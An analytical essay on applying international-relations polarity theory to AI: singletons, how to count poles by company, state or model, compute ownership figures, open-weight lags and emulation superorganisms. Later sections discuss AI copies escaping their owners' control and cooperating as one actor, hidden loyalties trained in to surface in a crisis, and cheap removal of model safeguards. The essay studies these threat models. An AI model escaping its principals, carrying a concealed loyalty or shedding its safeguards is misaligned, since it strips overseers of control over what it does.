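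A singleton can also form without anyone having such an advantage, for example if states gradually transfer their armies to a world republic by treaty. And a decisive advantage over foreign rivals may not be enough, because a singleton has to prevent internal threats as well as external ones. A country could defeat every rival abroad and still lose its supremacy in a civil war. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme and make its dominance permanent. They add that it isn't clear whether the winning state could maintain its own internal stability.

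## What polarity means in international relations theory

Writers on AI borrowed the word "multipolar" from international relations theory, where its meaning owes most to the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. His book *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded neorealism, which explains what states do mainly by their situation.

Waltz thought scholars could not fully explain war by pointing to particular kinds of government, economy or ideology. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, he notes that tribes, small principalities, empires, nations and street gangs have all fought wars. If such different groups keep fighting, part of the explanation probably lies in their circumstances. He modeled his approach on economics, where an economist can predict a good deal about a market from the number of firms in it, without knowing how anyone manages them.

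### How Waltz defines structure

Waltz defines the structure of a political system by its ordering principle, the functions of its units, and the distribution of capabilities among them.

The ordering principle is either hierarchy or anarchy. In a hierarchy, such as a country with a government, some have the authority to command and others have a duty to obey. Relations between states are anarchic in the sense that there is no government above them. States still trade, sign treaties and form alliances, but no higher authority can enforce these agreements, so each state has to look after its own security. Waltz calls this self-help.

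The functions of the units are the tasks they perform. Inside a country, farmers can rely on soldiers for protection and soldiers can rely on farmers for food, because a government regulates the exchange. A state that gave up its army to specialise in farming could not defend itself against its neighbours. Waltz concludes that anarchy pushes all states to attempt roughly the same tasks, even if some are much better at them than others. Since functions don't vary between states, he leaves them out when he describes international systems.

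Waltz describes the distribution of capabilities by counting great powers. A world with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. Other scholars have proposed numerical measures, but Waltz thought common sense could settle which states were great powers.

Waltz excludes facts about individual states, such as the size of their armies, from his definition of structure. He includes the distribution of capabilities because it isn't a property of any one state. Suppose a state has 100 units of power and its strongest rivals have 30 and 20, so it is the only great power. If one rival grows to 95, there are two great powers, although nothing about the first state has changed. If all three double their power instead, every state has changed but the distribution has not.

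Whether an actor is unified does not depend on which other actors are present, so unity is a unit-level attribute, while polarity is a property of the whole system.

### Two superpowers and a broken alliance

The United States and the Soviet Union each counted as one pole during the Cold War, although the Soviet Union was far more centralised. A single party controlled the Soviet government, and planners in Moscow set production targets for factories in fifteen republics. In the United States, fifty states had their own legislatures, courts and taxes, private firms decided what to make, and voters regularly replaced the government.

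Waltz treats every state as a single actor that wants at least to survive. He knows that real states contain quarrelling ministries and parties, but he makes this assumption to build a theory. The assumption is reasonable as long as somebody can commit the whole country to a war or a treaty. A group of AI instances could likewise count as one unit without being one mind, if somebody could commit all of them to a course of action.

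Waltz also thought that the superpowers' similar position made them behave alike. Both had been isolationist and had a reputation for impulsiveness, but they became cautious and flexible in crucial cases. We can't tell from the Cold War how much of this was due to bipolarity, because nuclear weapons, which Waltz classes as a unit-level change, arrived at almost the same time.

The split between the Soviet Union and China is a good test of whether shared beliefs turn two units into one. Both countries were ruled by communist parties, and they signed an alliance in 1950. By the 1960s they were denouncing each other in public, and in 1969 their soldiers fought on the border. Robert Keohane, in *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*, argues that American officials in the 1950s, who saw the world in ideological terms, could have used balance-of-power theory to recognize that a split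 was likely. The theory would also have given them reason to prepare for an understanding with China, the weaker of the two, as Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger eventually did.

Waltz doesn't count the split between the Soviet Union and China as one pole becoming two. The political scientist John Gerard Ruggie (1983), in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, a long review of Waltz's book, explains that alliances are one way states pursue their interests, whereas polarity depends only on the number of great powers. So a bipolar world doesn't become multipolar when a superpower loses an ally. Europe was still multipolar in 1914, although its great powers had formed two opposing alliances. Italy, which was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, stayed out of the First World War when it began and joined the other side a year later.

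Two governments that run copies of the same AI model would resemble the Soviet Union and China in some ways, since either could turn against the other. But copies can share much more than a doctrine. Marxism left the Soviet and Chinese parties free to decide what their own countries needed and who should lead the communist movement. AI systems aiming for exactly the same outcome for the world would have less to disagree about, though they would still need to find out that they agreed.

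### Why the number of poles matters

Waltz thought a major war was less likely in a bipolar world than in a multipolar one, partly because of how alliances work. In 1914, the partners in each European alliance were roughly equal, so each needed the others. When Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow, and a German victory over France would have been a defeat for Russia. No one could restrain all the members, and any of them could draw the rest into a war.

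In 1956, by contrast, Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, and the United States refused to support them. It even put heavy financial pressure on Britain. The United States could do this because it relied on its two allies for security much less than they relied on it.

Threats are also easier to identify when there are only two great powers. With several, each may hope that another will deal with an aggressor, and an aggressor may hope that no coalition will form. Waltz therefore sees miscalculation as the main danger of a multipolar world and overreaction as the main danger of a bipolar one. He considers overreaction the lesser evil because he thinks it leads at worst to unnecessary weapons and limited wars.

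That is a strong claim to base on a few decades of history. Ruggie points out that Waltz also uses "stable" in two senses. Bipolarity is more stable in the sense of avoiding system-wide wars, but multipolarity is more stable in the sense of lasting a long time, since Europe's multipolar system survived for three centuries. Ruggie adds that it was still unclear whether the Cold War would match the record of the multipolar nineteenth century after 1815. People who ask whether a world of several AI powers would be stable may likewise be asking whether it would be peaceful or whether it would last.

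### Unipolar worlds and singletons

A unipolar world has one great power, but it is still anarchic. A singleton in the strict sense replaces anarchy with hierarchy, because it can enforce its decisions. Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* distinguishes changes *in* the international system from changes *of* it. A fall in the number of great powers to two or one is a change in the system, because states provide for their security differently but still have to do it themselves. Only the end of anarchy would be a change of the system.

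Waltz wasn't entirely consistent about the labels. In 1988, he wrote that the system itself changes with the number of great powers, but he always treated anarchy as the deeper feature.

The United States after 1991 shows the difference between a unipolar power and a singleton. The Soviet Union had dissolved, and no other country could match American military power around the world. Yet India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite American pressure, as did North Korea in 2006, and Russia kept enough warheads to destroy the United States. The United States also could not tax other countries or allocate their territory, so it lacked both powers that Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires.

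A lead as large as the American one might still grow into a singleton, but Waltz gives a reason to doubt it, which Ruggie summarises with a comparison to elections. When one candidate looks likely to win, others join the winning side, because losing doesn't endanger them. Under anarchy, states may also join a rising power for a while. But if it seems close to dominating them all, they are likely to combine against it, because nobody would protect them once it did.

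The 1990s fit this expectation poorly. No alliance of great powers formed against the United States, and several former Soviet allies asked to join NATO, the American-led alliance. This may be because few governments expected the United States to conquer them. A company or state that seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI might frighten its rivals more, but they would still have to notice in time and have some way to stop it.

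Waltz also doubted that states would deliberately build a world government. He argued that a central agency strong enough to manage the world would depend on its members for its power, and that the more power it had, the harder they would struggle to control it. The political scientist Alexander Wendt has argued that a world state will eventually form anyway.

In *The Origins of War*, Waltz defines anarchy as the absence of a central monopoly of *legitimate* force. Read literally, this means the world would still be anarchic if a machine conquered it and controlled every weapon but almost nobody accepted its right to rule. However, no state could protect itself any longer, and Waltz's explanations depend mainly on states' need to protect themselves. It therefore seems more sensible to count a strict singleton as the end of anarchy whether or not its subjects accept its rule.

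### Would good values be enough?

Some scholars think that what happens inside states can make anarchy harmless. The best-known version is the democratic peace thesis, which holds that democracies do not fight one another. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, found it easy to imagine states living in peace without any government above them. If they are right, a world with enough democracies might get most of the benefits of a world government without having one.

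Waltz accepted that democracies rarely fight each other, but doubted that democracy was the reason. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, a fort on the Nile. Waltz agreed with the political scientist Christopher Layne that fear of Germany restrained them more than respect for each other as democracies. Definitions of democracy also tend to shift when war comes. Some American scholars had admired imperial Germany as a modern democratic state, but once the First World War began, its enemies decided that it wasn't the right kind of democracy.

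His main point was that a state "cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy". Even if every country became a democracy, nobody could guarantee that they would all stay democracies. The same problem arises for the five armed states whose AIs all have the goal of minimising suffering, since any state could retrain its AI.

AI could conceivably weaken this argument. A government can't prove to foreigners that its voters will stay peaceful, but two governments could in principle let each other inspect their AI systems and monitor any retraining. Inspectors currently can't learn much about a model's goals from its weights. If that changed, separate powers could base their trust on better evidence than reputation, even with no authority above them.

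### How writers on AI use the words

Writers on AI often use "multipolar" more broadly, to mean any world that no single agent has taken over. The 1990s were multipolar by that definition, although scholars of international relations treat them as the standard example of unipolarity. The draft paper *The polarity problem* uses "unipolar" for something much closer to a singleton than to the America of the 1990s.

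| World | Ordering principle | Great powers | Term in international relations | Common term in writing on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe in 1914 | Anarchy | Several | Multipolar | Multipolar |
| The Cold War | Anarchy | Two | Bipolar | Multipolar |
| The 1990s | Anarchy | One | Unipolar | Multipolar, since nobody took over |
| A world government | Hierarchy | Does not apply | Hierarchy, or world state | Singleton, sometimes "unipolar" |

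A forecast that AI will make the world "unipolar" could therefore mean that one country will be far ahead, or that independent countries will cease to exist.

The two groups also tend to count different things. Waltz counts states, while Kokotajlo counts AI minds and the companies that run them. Five AI companies in one country compete under a government that can tax them, break them up or jail their managers. In Waltz's terms, the companies are units in a hierarchy, however powerful their models are, unless they can defy that government.

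### Ruggie's criticism

Ruggie thought Waltz's theory was one of the most important contributions to the field in two decades, but argued that it could not account for the biggest change in a thousand years of European politics.

Medieval Europe had no central ruler, so by Waltz's definition it was an anarchy, like the modern world. But it worked very differently. Ruggie repeats a historian's example of a French king who might write on the same day to three rulers, none of them simply inside or outside France. The count of Flanders was his vassal but hard to control. The count of Luxembourg was a prince of the German empire who also received a regular pension from the French king. The king of Sicily ruled his own state but was also a French royal prince.

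Modern states, by contrast, claim exclusive authority within their borders. Ruggie compares this to private property, which gives an owner the right to keep everyone else out. He argues that Waltz dropped the functions of units too quickly, because Waltz asked only whether units do different things and should also have asked what principle separates them. That principle changed between the Middle Ages and the modern era, and it could change again.

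AI systems might partly bring back the medieval pattern of overlapping authority. A supplier can hold a model's weights while a customer writes its instructions and the government of a third country controls the data centre. If control of important AI systems were divided like this, it would be hard to say which pole their capabilities belonged to.

Ruggie also asked what causes changes of structure. He drew on the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought a society changes fundamentally as its "dynamic density" grows, meaning the quantity, speed and diversity of the dealings among its members. Ruggie's example came from the economic history of Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas. As markets widened and growing populations put pressure on land between 1300 and 1700, rulers reorganised property rights and protection on a larger scale. Millions of AI agents working much faster than people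 would greatly raise the quantity and speed of dealings between states, but this wouldn't necessarily change the basic rules. Ruggie tentatively thought that the growth in dealings up to his time had modified the system of states without breaking it.

His most general complaint was that structural change "ultimately has no source other than unit-level processes". Waltz's theory leaves those processes out, so it can explain why an international system persists but not why it changes.

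The end of the Cold War a few years later supports this complaint. In 1979, Waltz thought the bipolar world was robust and that only a united Europe with political competence and military power of its own might change it in the foreseeable future. Instead, the number of poles fell because one superpower broke up from within.

### Waltz's reply

Waltz (1996), in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, defended leaving the internal characteristics of states out of his theory. He was answering Colin Elman, who wanted to use neorealism to explain the decisions of individual governments, but the defence also applies to much of Ruggie's criticism. Waltz agreed that analysing a particular decision requires looking inside the state. But he argued that a theory is more than a list of everything that matters, and that adding a factor improves it only if someone can show how the factor fits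 with the rest. Economists have separate theories of markets and firms, and Waltz thought students of politics should likewise keep their theories of international politics and foreign policy separate until someone found a way to unite them.

He also conceded that a theory of international politics can explain what a state does only when outside pressure outweighs its internal disposition, which he said "seldom happens".

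This is a fair defence of a theory that tries to explain why wars recur under many kinds of government. It is less helpful for asking whether unified AI systems lead to a singleton, because that question is about how the inside of a unit changes the distribution of power, whereas Waltz takes the distribution as given and works out what follows from it. Donnelly (2023) considers Waltz's three-part definition neither accurate nor fruitful, but writes in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure* that scholars still largely take it for granted.

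### How the inside of a unit affects polarity

Unity and polarity are separate concepts, but unity can affect polarity, for example by making a state more capable. Waltz's list of what makes a great power includes political stability and competence, along with population, territory, resources, economic strength and military strength. A country can therefore become a pole by organising itself better, without gaining land. Ruggie notes that in North and Thomas's history, the economies of the Netherlands and Britain, where rulers' interests happened to favour efficient property rights, grew while other countries fell behind.

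Integration can also decide whether several actors count as one. The countries of the European Union have a very large combined economy, but each keeps its own army and can refuse to join a war. They would come much closer to being a single pole if one government could commit all of them to a war. Similarly, a million AI instances that can't work together may add little to their owner's power, but closer integration could turn the same chips into a much stronger actor.

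More unity doesn't always mean more power. The Soviet Union was more centralised than the United States, but it was the one that collapsed. This is only one case, and Soviet centralisation fell short of the unity people expect from AI copies. Planners in Moscow often lacked information that factory managers had, and the managers had reasons to mislead them. Copies that share goals and memory might avoid both problems.

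The international system also shapes how states are organised internally, through competition. When some states find better ways to strengthen themselves, Waltz writes, others "will emulate them or fall by the wayside". After Prussia defeated Austria and France, for example, other countries copied its general staff and conscription system. Carl Shulman has similarly argued that competition among emulated people would favour groups of copies ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

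This pressure is stronger when there are more competitors. Waltz notes that in a market with many firms, those that ignore a better method go out of business, so an economist hardly needs to know what happens inside any of them. When there are only a few large firms, each has more freedom and can even shape the market. He thought international politics resembled a market with few firms. The United States and the Soviet Union copied each other's missiles and satellites, but after four decades of rivalry they still had opposite political systems. A world with a few AI powers might also allow different ways of organising AI, at least for a while.

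The number of poles also depends on how quickly rivals imitate each other. Suppose two AI companies start out equal, and one finds a way to unify its copies so that its power doubles every year while its rival's doubles every two years. The leader will be about 1.4 times as strong if the rival adopts the method after one year, and four times as strong if that takes four years. If both then grow at the same rate, the ratio stays the same. Quick imitation would thus leave two unified systems and two poles, while slow imitation would give the first company longer to build a lead that its rival could not survive.

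## Which units to count: models, companies or states

Two equally strong AI companies in California are two poles if we count companies, but one if we count countries. They are also one pole if we count models and both run the same downloaded model. People could therefore disagree about the number of poles while agreeing on every fact about the chips, the software and the law.

Waltz could choose his units more easily, because states were the obvious actors in the wars he wanted to explain. He relied on common sense to identify the great powers, but it is less help with AI companies, whose shares of computing power are often close together. A simple formula can show how much the choice of unit matters.

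### The effective number of poles

Give each actor a share of total power, s₁, s₂ and so on, so that the shares add up to 1. The effective number of poles is

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

Four actors with a quarter of the power each give 1 / (4 × 0.0625) = 4. If one of the four has nearly all the power, the result is close to 1. Small actors hardly affect the result because the formula squares the shares. An actor with 1% of the power adds 0.0001 to the sum, while an actor with half adds 0.25. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is, and political scientists use its inverse to count the parties in a parliament.

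Suppose companies A, B and C are in one state and hold 30%, 25% and 25% of the world's computing power. Company D, in a rival state, holds the other 20%.

| Unit | Shares | Sum of squares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% | 0.255 | 3.9 |
| State | 80%, 20% | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Model, if D runs a copy of A's weights | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.375 | 2.7 |

Every row describes the same chips. D might have bought, downloaded or stolen A's weights. Counting by model then groups A with D, although their governments are rivals, and separates A from B, which is subject to the same laws.

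The formula can give the same effective number to very different distributions of power. One company with 50% and fifty companies with 1% each also come to 3.9, but that world is much closer to having a single leader than the world of A, B, C and D, so it helps to report the largest share alongside the effective number. Computing power is also only a rough measure of power. Russia would have a very small share in a count based on AI chips, but it has enough nuclear warheads to destroy any country that ranks above it.

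### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owned the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. These five American companies together owned 71% of the total, up from an estimated 63% at the start of 2024.

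If everyone else's holdings are too small to matter, these figures give an effective number of about eight owners. Counting by country gives a much smaller number. As of May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance, and China 15%. That gives an effective number of about 1.7 countries, while the figures from Bogaart and colleagues, 72% and about 10%, give 1.9.

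China's share depends heavily on what one measures:

| Measure | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that Chinese companies own | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Computing power delivered to China since 2022 | About 10% | Bogaart and colleagues |
| Computing power in gigawatts | About 11% | Europe 2031 |
| Performance of AI clusters in China, May 2025 | 15% | Epoch AI |

The gigawatt figure, from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, is probably higher than the ownership figure because Chinese chips do less computing with the same electricity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, note that chips from Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, lag behind Nvidia's in performance and efficiency.

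Epoch AI's ownership estimates also leave out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips amounting to more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a data centre's total power use at roughly twice that of its chips. On those assumptions, 1.5 gigawatts could run about a million H100s, roughly as much computing power as Epoch AI attributes to all Chinese companies together. The comparison is crude because the smuggling estimate is a year more recent and newer chips do more per watt. But even if doubled, the Chinese figure would be far below the American one.

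The companies that own AI chips often aren't the ones that use them. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, although Google develops competing models. Much of Google's computing power is unavailable to its own AI lab, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it out or needs it for other things (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026).

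Counting users therefore gives a different list of actors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest went to other uses, such as choosing which advertisements people see. The effective number of actors can't exceed five if we count only these labs. It could be far higher if we count every user, but most of the extra actors would be firms that few people consider contenders for world power.

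When an AI company rents computing power, it shares control with the cloud company. The AI company has the model weights and the staff who know how to improve them, but the cloud company can decline to renew the contract or, in an extreme case, switch off the machines. As long as the contract holds and other cloud companies have spare capacity, it seems reasonable to credit the AI company with the computing power. In a crisis, the cloud company's position would be stronger.

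One could also count chip manufacturers, further up the supply chain. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so this count would be close to one. TSMC could slow everyone's growth, but it can't command the chips it has already sold, so its power is more like a veto than the power of a pole.

### How far behind the followers are

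An actor's chip count indicates how much AI it can run. How good that AI is depends on the model, and the leaders are closer together in model quality than in chips.

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, while the leading American labs mostly keep theirs closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each major open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

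The lag depends on the measurement date. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag larger.

The gap between American and Chinese models may matter more for some dangerous skills than its average size suggests. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a select committee on China cites an American developer's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. The committees conclude that nobody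 can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Five months is close to six, but anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the committees note that removing its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars.

Open weights weaken the link between the number of developers and the number of poles. A country with many chips but no good AI lab could, within days, run a model about three months behind the best public one. That lag matters little if progress is slow, but it could leave the country very far behind if AI is rapidly speeding up its own development.

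### Chinese weights on American chips

American companies already use Chinese model weights. House committees examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. The models run on infrastructure in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that America's lead in chips and cloud services gives its Chinese competitors a platform for spreading their models.

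Airbnb's assistant is part of American AI if we count by chips, and part of Alibaba's if we count by weights. The earlier test, whether the larger system could rewrite the part, favours counting by chips, because Airbnb can retrain or delete its copies and Alibaba can't. The committees worry that a company that adopts a model also brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it". They may be partly right, since retraining a model for customer support may leave most of its other behaviour in place. But influence over how a chatbot phrases things is much weaker than command. Dependence may be the more serious problem, since replacing a model can take months and the next version might have a worse licence or never be released. The committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

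Skills also flow in the opposite direction. The committees write that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, produces a new set of weights that behaves like the original in some ways. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of China's progress comes from distillation, partly because some of the committees' evidence is classified.

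A distilled model does not belong to the original's pole. The first Soviet atomic bomb closely followed an American design that spies had passed on, but it made the Soviet Union a stronger rival of the United States. Similarly, an American lab cannot change or stop a Chinese model distilled from one of its own. But distillation affects how long the follower can keep up. A developer that relies heavily on a leader's outputs would fall further behind if the leader cut off access, and copying alone would never put it ahead.

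### Can companies be poles?

A government can regulate the companies in its territory, seize them or merge them. In December 1917, for example, the US government took over the country's competing private railroads and ran them as one system until 1920. If the government with jurisdiction over companies A, B and C took them over and ran them as one, the effective number by company would fall from 3.9 to 1.5, which is already the effective number by state.

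A merger could also make the merged companies stronger. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that success in AI depends on how much computing power a single project has. By its figures, which are now old, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10% and China's DeepSeek barely 1%. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts pooling its companies' chips and puts 10% of the world's computing power into one national effort. That would at least match OpenAI, although China as a whole had far fewer chips than the United States.

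Suppose power grows with the square of a project's computing power. If A, B, C and D stayed separate, their effective number would still be 3.7. If A, B and C merged, they would have 80² = 6,400 units of power against D's 20² = 400, or 94% of the total, and the effective number would fall to 1.1. Nobody knows whether the returns to scale are that steep. Pooling chips from many places is also harder than adding up shares. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, has roughly 7% of the computing power of the American company SpaceX's Colossus 2, so a Chinese national project would probably have to link many sites.

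Governments also influence companies without taking them over. In November 2026, Jensen Huang lost his job as head of Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. The board ruled out his return, then reinstated him 11 days after his departure. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the board said senior US officials had given it their views, and that President Trump told an interviewer afterwards that he had strongly favoured Huang's return. Reinstating Huang did not threaten Nvidia's survival, however, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a company would resist an order that did. Lawmakers can be more direct. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

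Companies have occasionally come close to being poles. By the early nineteenth century, the British East India Company had well over 100,000 soldiers, collected taxes from millions of people and fought wars against Indian states. It could do this largely because India was months from London by ship. Even so, Parliament regulated it more and more tightly, and in 1858, after a large rebellion, the British government took over its territories and its army.

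AI companies have no armies, and their staff, bank accounts and most of their data centres are within reach of the police. A reasonable test of whether such a company is a pole is whether it could refuse a direct order from its government without being punished. Almost certainly none could today. That could change if the government's soldiers, police and officials came to depend on the company's AI, because the government would then need the company's help to punish the company. The companies in Kokotajlo's scenario, with their large numbers of superintelligences, might pass the test easily. A government that saw this coming would have a strong reason to act while it still could.

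AI companies often describe the contest as one between states. Anthropic, writing about who might lead in 2028, sets out two scenarios for the United States and China and groups America with its allies. This is some evidence of how the people closest to the technology see the contest, though it is also what one would expect from a company trying to persuade the American government. By Waltz's standards, the allies are separate units too, since they could withdraw.

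The best unit depends on the question. Counting companies makes sense for predicting who will build a given system first, because companies compete for staff, chips and customers. Counting states makes more sense for predicting war, at least while states control the weapons.

### When the AI systems are the poles

Both ways of counting assume that people are in charge of the AI. An AI system's principal is the person, company or state it acts for. If the system does what its principal wants, its strength adds to the principal's power, so counting both would count the same power twice. Similarly, a government with a loyal army is one pole. If the army stages a successful coup, the generals hold the power, even though the soldiers and weapons have not changed.

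Where power lies depends on whose aims the system follows when they conflict with its principal's, and on whether the principal could stop it.

| | Principal could stop the system | Principal could not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **System follows its principal** | Power lies with the principal | Power lies with the principal while the loyalty lasts |
| **System follows its own aims** | Power lies with the principal, who may not have noticed the problem | Power lies with the system |

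The top right cell is the least secure for the principal. A ruler whose AI is loyal but unstoppable can do everything a powerful ruler can do, until a change in the AI's training or circumstances ends its loyalty. The bottom left cell can also be unstable, because a principal who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to use the off switch, and the system may grow more capable in the meantime.

This helps to decide when to count copies as one actor. Suppose that D runs A's weights and all the AIs obey their principals. The shared weights then make little difference to the distribution of power, and the effective number is 3.9 by company or 1.5 by state. Suppose instead that the copies at A and D escape control and cooperate. They then form a single actor with half the computing power, and the national border between their former owners no longer matters. B and C still obey, so if their government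 combines them, there are two equal poles, an AI system and a state.

If the escaped copies each want power for themselves, they are rivals even though their weights are identical. Counting by company, which gives 3.9, would then be right again, with two of the companies replaced by their own AIs.

A system can also have more than one principal. The developer of a rented model usually trains it to refuse certain requests, whatever the customer says. When the model refuses, it is following the developer, so the developer holds part of the power over it. Once the weights are downloaded, the developer can no longer intervene, but what it trained into the model remains until somebody removes it. A developer, or a government behind it, could in principle train in a hidden loyalty that shows itself only in a crisis. Counting by model would then be partly right even if every copy seemed to obey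 its owner. The committees warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests might miss. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it is far from showing that any model has such a loyalty.

Control could also pass to AI systems gradually, without any of them disobeying. Managers who approve nearly everything their AI recommends are still formally in charge, but whether they actually control the company depends on whether they would notice a bad recommendation and could run the company without the system.

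Kokotajlo has counted both AI systems and their principals, the people they act for. He counts systems when he refers to ten minds, which makes sense if the systems no longer answer to anyone. When he describes a possible oligarchy of CEOs and presidents, he is counting principals, which makes sense if the systems obey them.

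## Copy clans and superorganisms of brain emulations

Whether escaped copies of an AI would be one actor or several depends on what the copies want from each other. The most detailed work on that question predates today's AI systems and is about copied people. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026) calls the idea of a world with trillions of AIs "still fairly underexplored" and mentions Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", as one of the few works that explore it. Carl Shulman had already reached a more dramatic conclusion in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Hanson and Shulman agree on much about how emulations would work and die, but disagree about how large groups of emulations would be.

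### Clans, superorganisms and singletons

A copy clan is all the copies descended from one emulated person. Membership depends on ancestry, so a copy stays in the clan even if it comes to dislike the others. A superorganism, in Shulman's sense, is a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A copy can quickly stop belonging to a superorganism if its motives change.

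Emulations copied from the same person don't necessarily share aims. If a firm makes a hundred copies of a married engineer, all hundred will love the same husband and think of the same house as theirs, so they could come into conflict immediately. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, write that copying an AI produces agents with identical motivations if its goals are "non-indexical", meaning that they don't refer to whoever has them. People have many indexical goals, such as their own survival, so a clan of copied humans might start out with more internal conflict than copies of an AI whose developer chose its goals well.

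| Case | Copy clan | Superorganism | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million copies of one engineer who work for rival firms and fear deletion | Yes | No | No |
| A million copies of her who would accept deletion for a common cause | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same million, after they have taken control of the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A world republic of emulations from many clans, who mostly look after themselves | No | No | Yes |

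One clan could also contain several superorganisms at war with each other, for example if two governments each trained their own loyal copies of the same officer. A superorganism isn't necessarily a unified system, because members who would die for the same cause can still interfere with each other.

### Shulman's argument

Shulman assumes that emulations can do almost any job more cheaply than humans. He then asks which kinds of emulation would multiply.

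Shulman starts from the fact that people work much better at some times than at others. A firm could save an emulation's state regularly and keep the version from when it was sharpest. For each short task, the firm would start a copy of that version, delete it when the task was done and give the hardware to another fresh copy, so no copy would ever work while tired or bored. Suppose a worker sleeps for a third of the day and averages 60% of her peak output while awake. An emulation of her that ran continuously would average 40% of her peak output, so a chain of fresh copies would get 2.5 times as much work out of the same chips. Shulman thinks the gain could be severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, one copy could first learn what the job requires, and the firm could then duplicate that copy to do the separate pieces.

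This method involves deleting enormous numbers of emulations. Those who cared mainly about their own survival would rather escape, but members of a superorganism would willingly accept deletion.

Copying an emulation at its peak performance gives a one-time gain. Shulman thinks experimenting on copies could matter more, because those gains accumulate. A lineage could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, build the next generation from whichever did best and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the lineage would have to delete many of them to free hardware for the next attempt. If each generation were 1% more productive than the last, the hundredth would be 2.7 times as productive as the original.

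The same tools could produce workers that others can trust. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same loyalties, so a firm could learn about all of them by interviewing a few, putting them in staged situations and observing their software directly. Experience could change a copy's loyalties over time, but members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted before their values drifted. Fresh copies from the same file would replace them, and the group could have as many members with identical, stable motives as its hardware allowed.

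The tests may be less informative than they seem. Hanson expects ems to agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't tell from reality, so they will suspect a test in any unusual situation and behave well. That is useful to an employer, but a copy that resists a bribe because it suspects a test hasn't shown what it would do if it were sure the bribe was real. Observing the software would help only if somebody could read motives from it, and nobody can yet do that reliably even for much simpler AI models.

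Shared motives would also help a lineage profit from what it learned. If a lineage's improved copies were free to multiply and sell their own labour, they would do so until wages fell to the cost of the hardware, and the lineage would earn back little of what it had spent on experiments. Patents and copyrights might help, but people would be far more tempted to pirate a skilled worker than they are to pirate any software today. A superorganism could keep wages above the cost of hardware by limiting its own numbers.

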